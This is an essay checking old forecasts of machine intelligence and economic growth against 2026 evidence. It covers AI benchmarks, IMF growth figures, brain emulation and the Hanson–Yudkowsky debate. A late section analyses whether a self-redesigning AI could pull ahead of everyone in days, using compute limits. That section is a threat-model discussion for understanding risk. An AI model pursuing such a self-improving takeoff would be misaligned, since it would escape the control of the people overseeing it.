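Moravec compared growing machine abilities to water rising over a landscape ten years before Hanson used the same image. He placed arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. In 1998 he thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks "within another half century".

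In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argued from evolution. He wrote that rational thinking is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and that people are not very good at it and had seemed good only because they had no competition. Seeing and moving are hundreds of millions of years old, so natural selection has had time to refine them. A machine should therefore overtake people at proofs long before it can match them at clearing a table.

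A result in mathematics supports this. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's Claude model. He wrote no conventional paper, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two separate tools to compare the theorem with the accepted formal statement, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers.

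*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. OpenAI had obtained most of the results it released in October from a single prompt each. Those results are therefore better evidence of what a machine can do without much help than the Riemann proof, which is evidence of what a machine can do with an expert.

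Theorem proving also turned out to be much harder than Moravec implied by placing it in the "foothills". His example was EQP, a program that in 1996 ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. The run took about 150 trillion instructions, which his brain-equivalent machine would execute in a second and a half. Getting from there to the Riemann hypothesis took another thirty years and an enormous increase in computing.

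Social interaction fits Moravec's picture less well. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI had been more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion is only part of social interaction, and the result doesn't show whether AI can calm a frightened child or notice that a colleague is upset. Still, machines surpassed experts at a skill Moravec would have placed among the hardest for them, while they were still learning to wipe kitchen counters. His evolutionary argument fits this result better than his map does. Language evolved more recently than hands and eyes, so by that argument it should be easier for machines, and he could have put conversation lower on the map.

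Moravec was also wrong about the order in which machines would gain abilities. In his scheme, robots would first learn to perceive, act and simulate the world around them, and only the fourth generation would add powerful reasoning. He thought this order was necessary because a reasoning program's symbols mean nothing until something connects them to physical reality. A medical program, for instance, needed a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. Language models learned to reason from text, and became useful at mathematics, without first learning to perceive and act through a robot. Whether they connect words to the world in the way Moravec meant is disputed.

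The mixed results bear on his larger claim that faster hardware is the main source of progress. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano used measurements of old and new chess programs to separate the effects of hardware and software. A modern program would need about a fiftieth of the computing to match the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern hardware would cut the cost of the same performance by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more on this comparison. But software mattered more at the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs could not reach it on any realistic computer.

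In the same discussion, Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile these results. Each method improves with extra computing only up to a point, after which the gains shrink, and a new method mainly raises that point. On this view, faster computers make progress possible, but someone still has to find a method that can use them. Researchers found such methods fairly soon for chess and language, but they have not found one for household robots, even though enough computing has been available for years.

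### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

By December 2026 machines could do some mental work better than almost anyone, but they could not match people across nearly all of it. One of the more direct tests is the *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients have paid for, at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

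That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, but the best model still falls short on most projects. A second professional would not score 100 per cent either, since people's work varies, so the model's distance from human level is somewhat smaller than its distance from 100 per cent. The index also covers only work that someone can hand over as a finished project, which leaves out finding out what the project should be, a large part of many ordinary jobs.

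Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the important findings. This is one organisation's judgement of its own kind of work against a high standard, and two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. But a machine that could do nearly all mental work would meet the standard on at least one task in such a sample.

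Some people in the field expect the gap to close soon. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly a machine with the mental abilities of a typical person, at over 50 per cent before 2028. Digg reported in November 2026 that his provisional figure was 65 per cent. If he is right, such a machine will arrive slightly before Moravec expected "human equivalence" (2028) and Kurzweil expected people to have largely mastered the software for intelligence (2029). Legg's estimate can't confirm either forecast, because it is itself a forecast and leaves about a one-in-three chance that the machine comes later or never.

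The more demanding version of Moravec's forecast, a freely moving machine with a human intellect by 2040, has fourteen years left. Whether it comes true now depends more on the body than on the intellect. A machine could match a typical person at desk work in 2028 and still be unable to clean a stranger's kitchen reliably. Moravec would then have been nearly right about the date but wrong about which half of the problem was harder to finish.

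## Economic growth up to 2026 against the forecasts

In 2001 Hanson cited a median date of about 2025 for the start of an era in which the world economy doubles every one to two years, which is growth of 41 to 100 per cent a year. He took the date from his study of past growth modes.

The growth figures in the table come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Those for 2023 and 2024, and the US figure for 2025, are from its *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The rest are from its October 2026 outlook, as reported in Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Productivity is output per hour worked in American businesses other than farms. The annual productivity figures are from the November release of *Productivity and Costs* (2026) by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and the 2026 figure is from the BLS revision of 8 December.

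| Year | World growth | US growth | US productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 3.1% (forecast) | 2.3% (forecast) | 2.4% (third quarter, on a year earlier) |

The forecast for which Hanson gave a date failed. At the 2025 growth rate, the world economy would double in about twenty years, ten to twenty times as long as the doubling time he cited. Growth averaged 3.3 per cent over these four years, the same as from 2008 to 2017, so it has not begun to rise.

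War in the Middle East slowed growth in 2026 by raising the price of oil, but the effect was too small to have masked a new growth mode. In April the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026) included a severe scenario in which energy prices stayed high into 2027, and even this lowered world growth in 2026 by only 1.3 percentage points. Adding all 1.3 points back would bring world growth to 4.4 per cent.

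American productivity growth supports the optimists slightly more. It has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent over the previous twelve years. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so growth has only returned to normal after a weak period. The IMF expected the recent strength to fade.

### Kurzweil on growth and income

Kurzweil also expected faster growth, and his one numerical forecast failed too. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, traces the forecast to an article of January 2001. Policymakers then thought the American economy could safely grow by at most 3.5 per cent a year. Kurzweil wrote that it could safely grow that much in less than a year, which implies annual growth above 3.5 per cent.

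Between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021. The 2021 figure was a rebound. The economy shrank by 2.1 per cent in 2020 and grew by 6.2 per cent in 2021, an average of about 2 per cent a year. Kurzweil also expected recessions to be "shallow and short lived", but the deepest one since the 1930s came about seven years later. He left the growth passage out of later reprints.

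More than twenty years ago, the economist Arnold Kling thought the United States could easily pay for its pensions and health care if output per person in 2025 was more than five times as high as when he wrote. A fivefold rise in twenty years requires growth of more than 8 per cent a year per person. According to IMF figures, total American output in 2025 was only about 43 per cent above its 2007 level, and output per person had risen by less because the population grew.

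In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle and argued that official statistics miss most of the benefit of computing. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and added that much to measured output. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars. He valued free services by the time people spend on them. Americans who used social media spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020, which came to $287 billion a year at the minimum wage. The same method put the benefit of all social media to Americans at more than $1 trillion in 2019.

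Some of this benefit is real, but the method exaggerates it. Someone who spends half an hour on Facebook might otherwise have watched television and enjoyed it nearly as much, so the gain is only the difference in enjoyment. Even the full trillion dollars is only about 5 per cent of American output in 2019. Spread over the fifteen years after Facebook opened, it would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. That might make up the shortfall for a forecast that was a few tenths of a point too high, but growth was around 40 points a year below what Hanson's date implied.

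FAI adds that benefits outside measured output cannot be taxed. If Kurzweil is right that the gains went there, they do not help with the public debts that Kling thought growth would shrink.

### Whether the condition has been met

The forecast from Hanson's growth model is separate and applies only once machines can replace most workers for less than their wages, so the failure of the 2025 date does not refute it. Machines in late 2026 do not meet that condition, since the best AI agent completes about two fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard and robots are only beginning to do household chores.

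Business surveys also suggest that little replacement has happened. About a quarter of American firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. These figures measure how many firms use AI but not how much work it does, so a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has automated its call centre.

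McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit. That share was no higher than before, although the models had improved a great deal in the meantime. Profit is an imperfect measure, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers. But if AI were replacing large numbers of employees, far more than 37 per cent of companies would notice some effect on their accounts.

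Investment has grown much faster than reported profits. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on fears about AI spending, capital budgets for the year are about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. They total up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, and most of the increase is for data centres. The Next Web reported the same month that these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including leases of up to thirty years.

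These sums are enormous for individual companies but small relative to the world economy. The IMF projected world output of about $126 trillion for 2026, so the four companies' budgets are about 0.6 per cent of it. In Hanson's example, investment is about three quarters of output once machines do the work.

The boom nevertheless affects growth. The rise in the four budgets from 2025 to 2026 is about a quarter of one per cent of world output, and the IMF says that demand for AI is offsetting some of the damage from expensive energy. The IMF also estimates that AI adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026, according to Republic World's *IMF Flags Resilient 2026 Outlook Despite Trade Headwinds, Bets on AI Boom*. Building a data centre raises output during construction, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for it, but Hanson's acceleration requires the finished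 machines to do enough work to pay for more machines.

The IMF warned in January 2026 that investors might become less optimistic about AI's effect on productivity, cut their spending and set off a fall in share prices. That would be a milder version of the slump that Ford's objection to Hanson implies.

### Hanson's formula at measured prices

Hanson assumed that computer prices fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. Epoch AI's data on AI chips imply that prices have fallen about 40 per cent a year since 2023, so he was slightly too cautious about hardware. Using the measured rate with his other numbers unchanged raises growth after full replacement from 45 to 51 per cent a year and shortens the doubling time from 18 months to 16.

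The formula also gives predictions for the period before replacement is complete. The table lists them for several stages of the gradual version of the model, using the measured fall in prices.

| Share of labour's weight moved to machines | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 15 years |
| 1% | 4.8% | 15 years |
| 10% | 6.9% | 10 years |
| 25% | 10.9% | 6 years |
| 50% | 19.6% | 3.5 years |
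| All | 51% | 16 months |

The first row is above the actual growth rate, partly because Hanson assumed that population would grow by 1.5 per cent a year. Lowering his figure for general technical progress until the first row matches actual growth makes little difference to the last row, which stays just under 50 per cent.

On these numbers, Hanson's model implies that if machines took over a tenth of human work, growth should eventually rise by more than two percentage points. Economists would notice such a rise, and they have not seen one. The IMF's estimate of up to 0.3 points would mean that machines had taken over about 1 per cent of the work. The comparison is loose, because the formula gives long-run rates and companies have owned most of their AI chips for only a year or two. But if machines were plainly doing a quarter of all work in the 2030s and world growth were still 3 per cent,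 the model would be wrong.

The price of chips is also only part of the cost of a machine worker, which needs electricity, a building and sometimes a body. If chips make up half the cost and nothing else gets cheaper, the cost of a machine worker falls at only 20 per cent a year at first, and growth after full replacement is 28 per cent instead of 51. As chips become a smaller part of the cost, the total falls more slowly, and growth declines towards the 4.3 per cent that Hanson's formula gives when prices stop falling. Growth can stay fast only if machines also make power stations, buildings and robot bodies cheaper.

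### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would precede a growth explosion. He reasoned that cheap computing can cause one only if it is a good substitute for other inputs, above all labour. If it is, several economic statistics should move in a particular direction as computing gets cheaper. He found that most had not, and that the rest would take about a century to move far enough, so he concluded that a singularity was not near. Three of his tests can be repeated with American data up to 2026.

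One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up, since each year's growth should tend to exceed the last as machines take over more tasks. American productivity growth failed this test because it rose to 3.2 per cent in 2024 but fell back to 2.3 per cent in 2025. The BLS estimates that total factor productivity, the part of this growth that more equipment and better-trained workers do not explain, contributed 1.5 percentage points in 2024 and 0.8 in 2025.

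Another test is whether the stock of capital is growing faster than output. When machines can do people's work, it is profitable to keep building them even though the number of people hardly changes, so capital should grow faster than output. The BLS found that the capital in use by private businesses outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, while output grew by a little over 3 per cent. These figures stop before the largest spending on data centres, so the result could change, but 2.7 per cent is far below the roughly 50 per cent a year at which capital grows in Hanson's model after the transition.

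The third test, whether a growing share of income goes to the owners of capital, comes out positive. In the third quarter of 2026 workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. However, workers' share has been falling since about 2000, long before companies had language models, and economists have also blamed weaker unions, foreign competition and the market power of large companies. Hourly compensation was still 0.7 per cent higher after inflation than a year earlier, whereas in Hanson's model wages fall by about 30 per cent a year once machines can do most jobs.

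### Full automation and the slowest task

Economists disagree about what will happen if machines improve enough to meet Hanson's condition. Tom Davidson, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and found it plausible this century, mainly because machine researchers could restart the feedback loop Kremer described, and machines can multiply much faster than people.

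Erdil and Besiroglu reached a similar view in 2023 after examining a long list of objections. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unjustified because regulation or physical bottlenecks might prevent such growth.

The growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are more sceptical. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they model production as a chain whose weak links limit output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their finding that AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable some time after 2100.

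House-building shows why weak links matter so much. Suppose a house takes 100 hours of work, and machines learn to do 50 of them instantly and for free. Builders can now build twice as many houses in the same time, but making the machines better at those 50 hours of work will not help further, because the other 50 still need people. Output would be ten times its original level if machines could do 90 of the hours, and a hundred times if they could do 99. If machines went from doing none of the hours to doing 90 over twenty years, output would grow by about 12 per cent a year. That growth would stop if machines then stayed at 90.

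Hanson's formula has no such ceiling, because enough of one input can make up for a shortage of any other. After full replacement, each thousandfold increase in computers multiplies output by about 6.5. In the house-building example, more computers would not help with the tasks that machines can't perform. The two approaches agree much more closely if machines can do every task, since no human task is then left to limit output.

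Coey thinks Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out much of what makes AI different. In the model, new ideas improve every task in the same general way, whereas companies have good reason to direct research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent AI speeding up its own development. Its numbers come from more than forty years of history, most of it before AI could write software.

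Coey suggests adding digital workers that could do the same tasks as people and would grow in number with investment. Hanson did something similar, but Coey would add them separately for each task. A task that machines do badly would then remain a bottleneck even if they did the others very cheaply. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

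The growth figures up to 2026 do not settle this argument, because both sides expect modest growth while people still do most tasks. Later figures will help settle it if machines take over around half of all work, because the two sides' predictions then differ. Hanson's formula gives growth of about 20 per cent a year in that case, for as long as computers keep getting cheaper. If weak links limit output, it would roughly double during the change, and growth would then slow until machines learned more tasks. If the change took twenty years, annual growth would be only about 3.5 percentage points higher during that time.

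The argument from regulation is harder to quantify. Governments could require human doctors, teachers or judges however good the machines became, and these jobs would then be weak links that limit growth. But to prevent explosive growth, the restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere. If countries with 1 per cent of world output allowed full automation and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, their output would match that of the rest in about twenty years. Regulation could still delay explosive growth for a long time if the countries that make advanced chips refused to sell them to countries that allowed full automation.

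### Forecasts for the next few years

Some recent forecasts of AI's effect on growth are hundreds of times higher than others. The low ones usually start with today's tasks. Daron Acemoglu's calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the best known:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within ten years, which is 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
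3. AI would cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27 per cent, or their total cost by about 14 per cent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a rise in productivity of about 0.7 per cent over the whole decade.

The 23 per cent figure in the second step looks too low for machines as capable as those of 2026. It comes from a study of computer vision, which is often expensive to adapt to a particular workplace. But even if companies automated every affected task and halved the labour cost of each, productivity would rise by only about 5 per cent in ten years. To predict explosive growth, a forecaster has to reject the first step and assume that machines will do nearly all tasks, including ones that do not yet exist.

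The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used a similar method in September 2025 and expected AI to raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035. At the other extreme, FAI quotes Elon Musk as forecasting double-digit growth "within 12 to 18 months" and calling triple-digit growth possible in about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon guessed that American growth would exceed 5 per cent in 2027.

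| Forecaster | Forecast | Extra growth a year, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US productivity 0.7% higher after ten years | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US output 1.5% higher by 2035 | 0.15 points |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | 0.3 points |
| IMF | Up to 0.3 points on world growth in 2026 | Up to 0.3 points |
| Roon | US growth above 5% in 2027 | About 3 points |
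| Musk | Growth of at least 10% by about mid-2027 | About 8 points |
| Musk | Growth of at least 100% possible by about 2030 | About 98 points |

Musk's last figure matches the faster end of the range that Hanson cited for 2025, but for a date about five years later. Reaching it would require growth more than forty times the present American rate. In April 2026 the IMF projected American growth of only 1.8 per cent for 2031. That projection is weak evidence against Musk's figure, because economists at such institutions extend recent history and would probably miss a sudden change until it had begun.

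FAI also fitted a simple statistical model to American growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range in which growth should fall 99 times out of 100 if nothing fundamental changed. A quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 per cent would be well outside that range, but a quarter at 5 per cent would be inside it, so Roon could be right about 2027 even if nothing fundamental had changed in the economy.

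A single quarter of fast growth proves little. In the third quarter of 2026, the output of American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but it was only 2.6 per cent higher than a year earlier. The BLS had put the quarter's rate at 3.7 per cent in its November release, so one revision raised it by 1.2 percentage points. Growth as fast as Hanson described would be hard to mistake for noise of this size, since an economy that doubles every two years grows by 9 per cent in three months.

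## Brain emulations, trained networks and the speed of change

Hanson's growth formula applies to any machine that can replace a worker, however people build it. He also forecast that engineers would probably copy human brains before they learned to design minds, whereas Yudkowsky expected a designed AI that would improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks or hours. Companies have since come closest to human-level machines by training neural networks on human writing, a method neither man predicted in their 2008 debate.

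### Copying a brain without understanding it

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared brain emulation to porting software. A programmer who understands the language a program is written in can move it to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works. Similarly, scientists might learn how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours, record the state and connections of every part of one person's brain, and run a model of that brain on a computer. The model would act like that person even if no one understood how brains produce thought.

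In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson later listed the three technologies that brain emulation requires: cheap, fast computers that do many operations at once, a way to scan an individual brain finely enough to record which cells connect to which, and a computer model of how each kind of brain cell behaves.

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before designed AI because nine years of AI research had given him the impression that designing intelligence was one of the hardest tasks people had ever attempted. He therefore expected computers to match the brain's power well before programmers knew how to use it. In 1994 he called the scenario "rather likely" but gave no date. By 2008 he thought emulations were only slightly more likely than designed AI to come first, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), blogger 1a3orn's point-by-point grading of the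 debate.

In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his 2016 book of that name, Hanson said he had asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability. At that rate, designed AI would take two to four centuries to cover the whole distance, which would leave plenty of time for emulations to arrive first.

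The book describes a society of emulations in great detail. In an interview with Hanson in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Fitch points out that Hanson puts the odds of the book's forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. Those odds apply to the forecast as a whole, not to whether emulations will come. A book that made 100 independent claims, each with a 93 per cent chance of being right, would also have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting them all right.

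### How far emulation has come

Computing is the most advanced of the three technologies. Hanson assumed in 1994 that an emulation would need 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. A single H100 chip now performs about that many operations a second, but providing that much memory would take nearly 1,600 H100s, costing about $40 million. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with greatly simplified neurons.

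Brain scanning has improved a lot, though only for small animals. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams for a worm and for several adult fruit flies, and they are correcting the diagrams for young zebrafish. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for the fish.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the result by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. That is roughly $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. At the same rates, a human brain with 100 billion neurons would cost $10–30 trillion, or between a twelfth and a quarter of a year's world output. But checking makes up at least 97 per cent of the total, so software that did it reliably could greatly reduce the cost.

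Models of brain cells are the weakest part of brain emulation. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but little about how they behave, and no method can yet record individual pulses from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Scientists also don't know which biological details an emulation could leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

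No one has yet built either a human emulation or a designed machine that matches people at nearly all mental work, so it isn't settled which will come first. But designed AI is far ahead, so 1a3orn gives the point to Yudkowsky, while noting that both men were very unsure about timing. If AI reaches that level first and then helps scientists finish the first emulation, the condition in Hanson's title will still not have been met.

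Some of his reasoning about uploads applies to any worker made of software. He expected early uploads to find work that needed little physical contact with the world, such as writing novels and doing mathematics, and he thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. AI has followed that order much more closely than the order Moravec predicted, in which robots would see and act before they could reason.

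### The points at issue in 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated each other in a series of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed, mainly about whether one AI could outgrow everyone else.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets ahead? | One project | A whole economy of people, firms and AIs | Hanson |
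| What does progress depend on? | About ten deep insights, or even one or two | Thousands of small improvements | Mostly Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson, by less than it first seems |
| Do machines need accumulated human knowledge? | A good design can skip most of it | Yes | Hanson |
| Should people write that knowledge out for machines by hand? | No | It looks promising | Yudkowsky |
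| Can AI systems share what they learn? | Only with difficulty | Yes, as designs converge | Mostly Hanson |
| How general will they be? | Able to learn many jobs | Collections of specialised tools | Yudkowsky |

In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute was raising money to build its own self-improving AI. The plan made sense given his rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Moravec, by contrast, estimated that such a mind needed at least 200,000 times as much computing power as an AI researcher's machine had in 1998.

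No small team has pulled ahead in this way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are two of the strongest and score about equally on Epoch AI's index, and both companies sell their models to anyone who will pay. According to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic expected about $4.7 billion. This is much closer to Hanson's picture of projects that grow by trading with everyone else. But he imagined many companies supplying specialised parts, and instead a few very large companies each build a general model.

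**Insights and computing power.** AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success set off the current boom, appeared in 2012. Its makers mostly used an old method on much faster hardware. The computing used to train leading systems then doubled about every six months until 2020, increasing about 65,000-fold. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", so 1a3orn awards him this point decisively.

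Later measurements suggest that the award was too generous. Astral Codex Ten's figures for recent progress imply that better algorithms make a given amount of computing three times as effective each year, while the amount of computing grows about 3.6-fold. Algorithms therefore account for a little under half of the combined growth, measured in doublings. Yudkowsky was still wrong to think that researchers could do without vast amounts of hardware. His claim about the desktop computer is harder to refute, because a program that efficient might exist even if no one has found it.

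It is also unclear how many of the algorithmic gains count as deep insights. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, probably does. But 1a3orn cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a hundred little things, which sounds more like Hanson's account of how technology advances.

**Human knowledge.** Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades typing facts about the world into a database in a form a program could reason with. He expected AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's program understood almost nothing about the real world, and his judgement has held up much better than Hanson's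 views.

Language models nevertheless support Hanson's broader claim that machines need what people have already learned. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written and choose the mix of sources carefully. But Hanson was wrong about how machines would get this knowledge. They learned it from the writing itself, without anyone first translating it into logic.

**Sharing between systems.** In 2008 AI researchers used very different designs, and Yudkowsky thought this would keep one system's improvements from spreading to others. He argued that even two identical programs might each learn about apples and store the idea in a form the other could not read. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many rival designs and then settle on one. AI researchers have since largely settled on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language,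 images and speech. Researchers can also merge two versions of the same image generator by averaging their weights.

Companies still train many of their major models from scratch, however, and the leading companies keep their models' weights secret. Their methods spread more easily than their finished networks. Information can also pass from one model to another as ordinary text, which gives very different systems the common language Yudkowsky thought they would lack.

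**Generality.** Yudkowsky argued that a machine could not do biological research as well as a person unless it could also learn many other jobs. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson still held that the key to intelligence was a large collection of tools, none fully general. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. Hanson also told AI Impacts that insects are clever mainly because they handle many small, messy problems reliably. Household robots still struggle to do that, which fits his view.

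### How the two men score the debate

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, thinks he won the debate. He discusses a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It surpassed the best human players in three days, discarding centuries of accumulated strategy. He also noted that programs had gone from losing to every professional to far surpassing them all within about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it, but said that reality had turned out more extreme than his own position.

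Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always expected narrow tools to improve quickly. His *How Different AGI Software*, written after an earlier version of the program, made the related argument that single innovations occasionally matter a great deal but most value comes from many small ones.

Both men could claim that Go fitted their views because neither had said beforehand what a game-playing program would show. Go has exact rules, so a program can practise without people and the winner is always clear. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a video game in which players see only part of the map, needed human games to start learning. Go is therefore a better guide to fields where a machine can check its own work, such as formal mathematics, than to running a business.

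Yudkowsky later made a similar claim about GPT-3, which he said was simpler and more general than even he had argued AI would be. In support, he recalled telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no special brain region for designing cars. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for this argument and could not find it. The evidence on generality still favours Yudkowsky, but the text of the debate is a more reliable record of what he argued than his memory.

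1a3orn concludes that Hanson did slightly better overall, and that a reasonable grader could put the result anywhere from a tie to a clear win for him. The test is whose readers would have been more surprised by later events. It's a sensible test for vague claims, but the result depends on how much weight each question gets. A grader would favour Hanson if they cared mainly about how the industry works, or Yudkowsky if they cared mainly about how capable one system can be.

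### Could an AI still pull ahead in days?

None of this settles whether AI will "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden local jump in ability, which gave the debate its name. AI systems already help with AI research. At the end of 2025 they slightly outscored human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. Progress since then has been fast, but there has been no jump within hours or weeks. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. But he expected the jump only after years of slower progress towards a critical point, and AI systems that still need people for much of the research may not have reached it.

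In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that hardware limits make such a jump unlikely, though possible. An AI that redesigns itself has to train the new version, which takes a great deal of computing. He estimates that reaching human level would take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and that each further step might take ten times as many. When he wrote, the world had fewer than a million top AI chips, which could together perform about 10^26 operations a day. At his higher estimate, one step beyond human level would take all of them about ten days.

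That limit has since loosened. The AI chips that companies bought in the last quarter of 2025 could, at peak speed, perform about 4 × 10^26 operations a day, which would cut the ten days to between two and three. But developers have already used more than 10^26 operations to train single models without reaching human level. If the true requirement is ten times Cannell's higher estimate, the step would take more than three weeks even on the newer chips. Either way, one AI would need hardware that many rival companies own, so his argument is stronger against a small secret project than against a company with a large share of the world's chips.

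### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson's dates for human-level AI have moved later as the technology has improved. In 1998 he thought a new growth mode was likely within a century. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary in which he expects the next economic transition "sometime in the next few centuries". In a 2024 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, published as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, he agreed that people might still do some jobs better than machines in 2100 and called the idea "not at all crazy".

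None of these dates has arrived, but the reasoning behind them already looks doubtful. If the field covers 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human level every twenty years, it should have covered only 2.5 to 5 per cent since *The Age of Em* came out. In that time AI went from beating people at Go to finding proofs of famous conjectures and completing two fifths of a set of professional freelance projects. No one can measure the distance exactly, but it is hard to describe this progress as 5 per cent of it or less.

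Hanson told AI Impacts that people who had worked in AI for a long time were the best judges of how far AI still had to go, and that he would be very surprised to find one with broad experience who said "We're almost there." That was a reasonable summary of opinion in 2019, but it no longer is. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg of DeepMind put the chance of a machine with a typical person's mental abilities before 2028 at over 50 per cent. Hanson's method would therefore give a much earlier date today.

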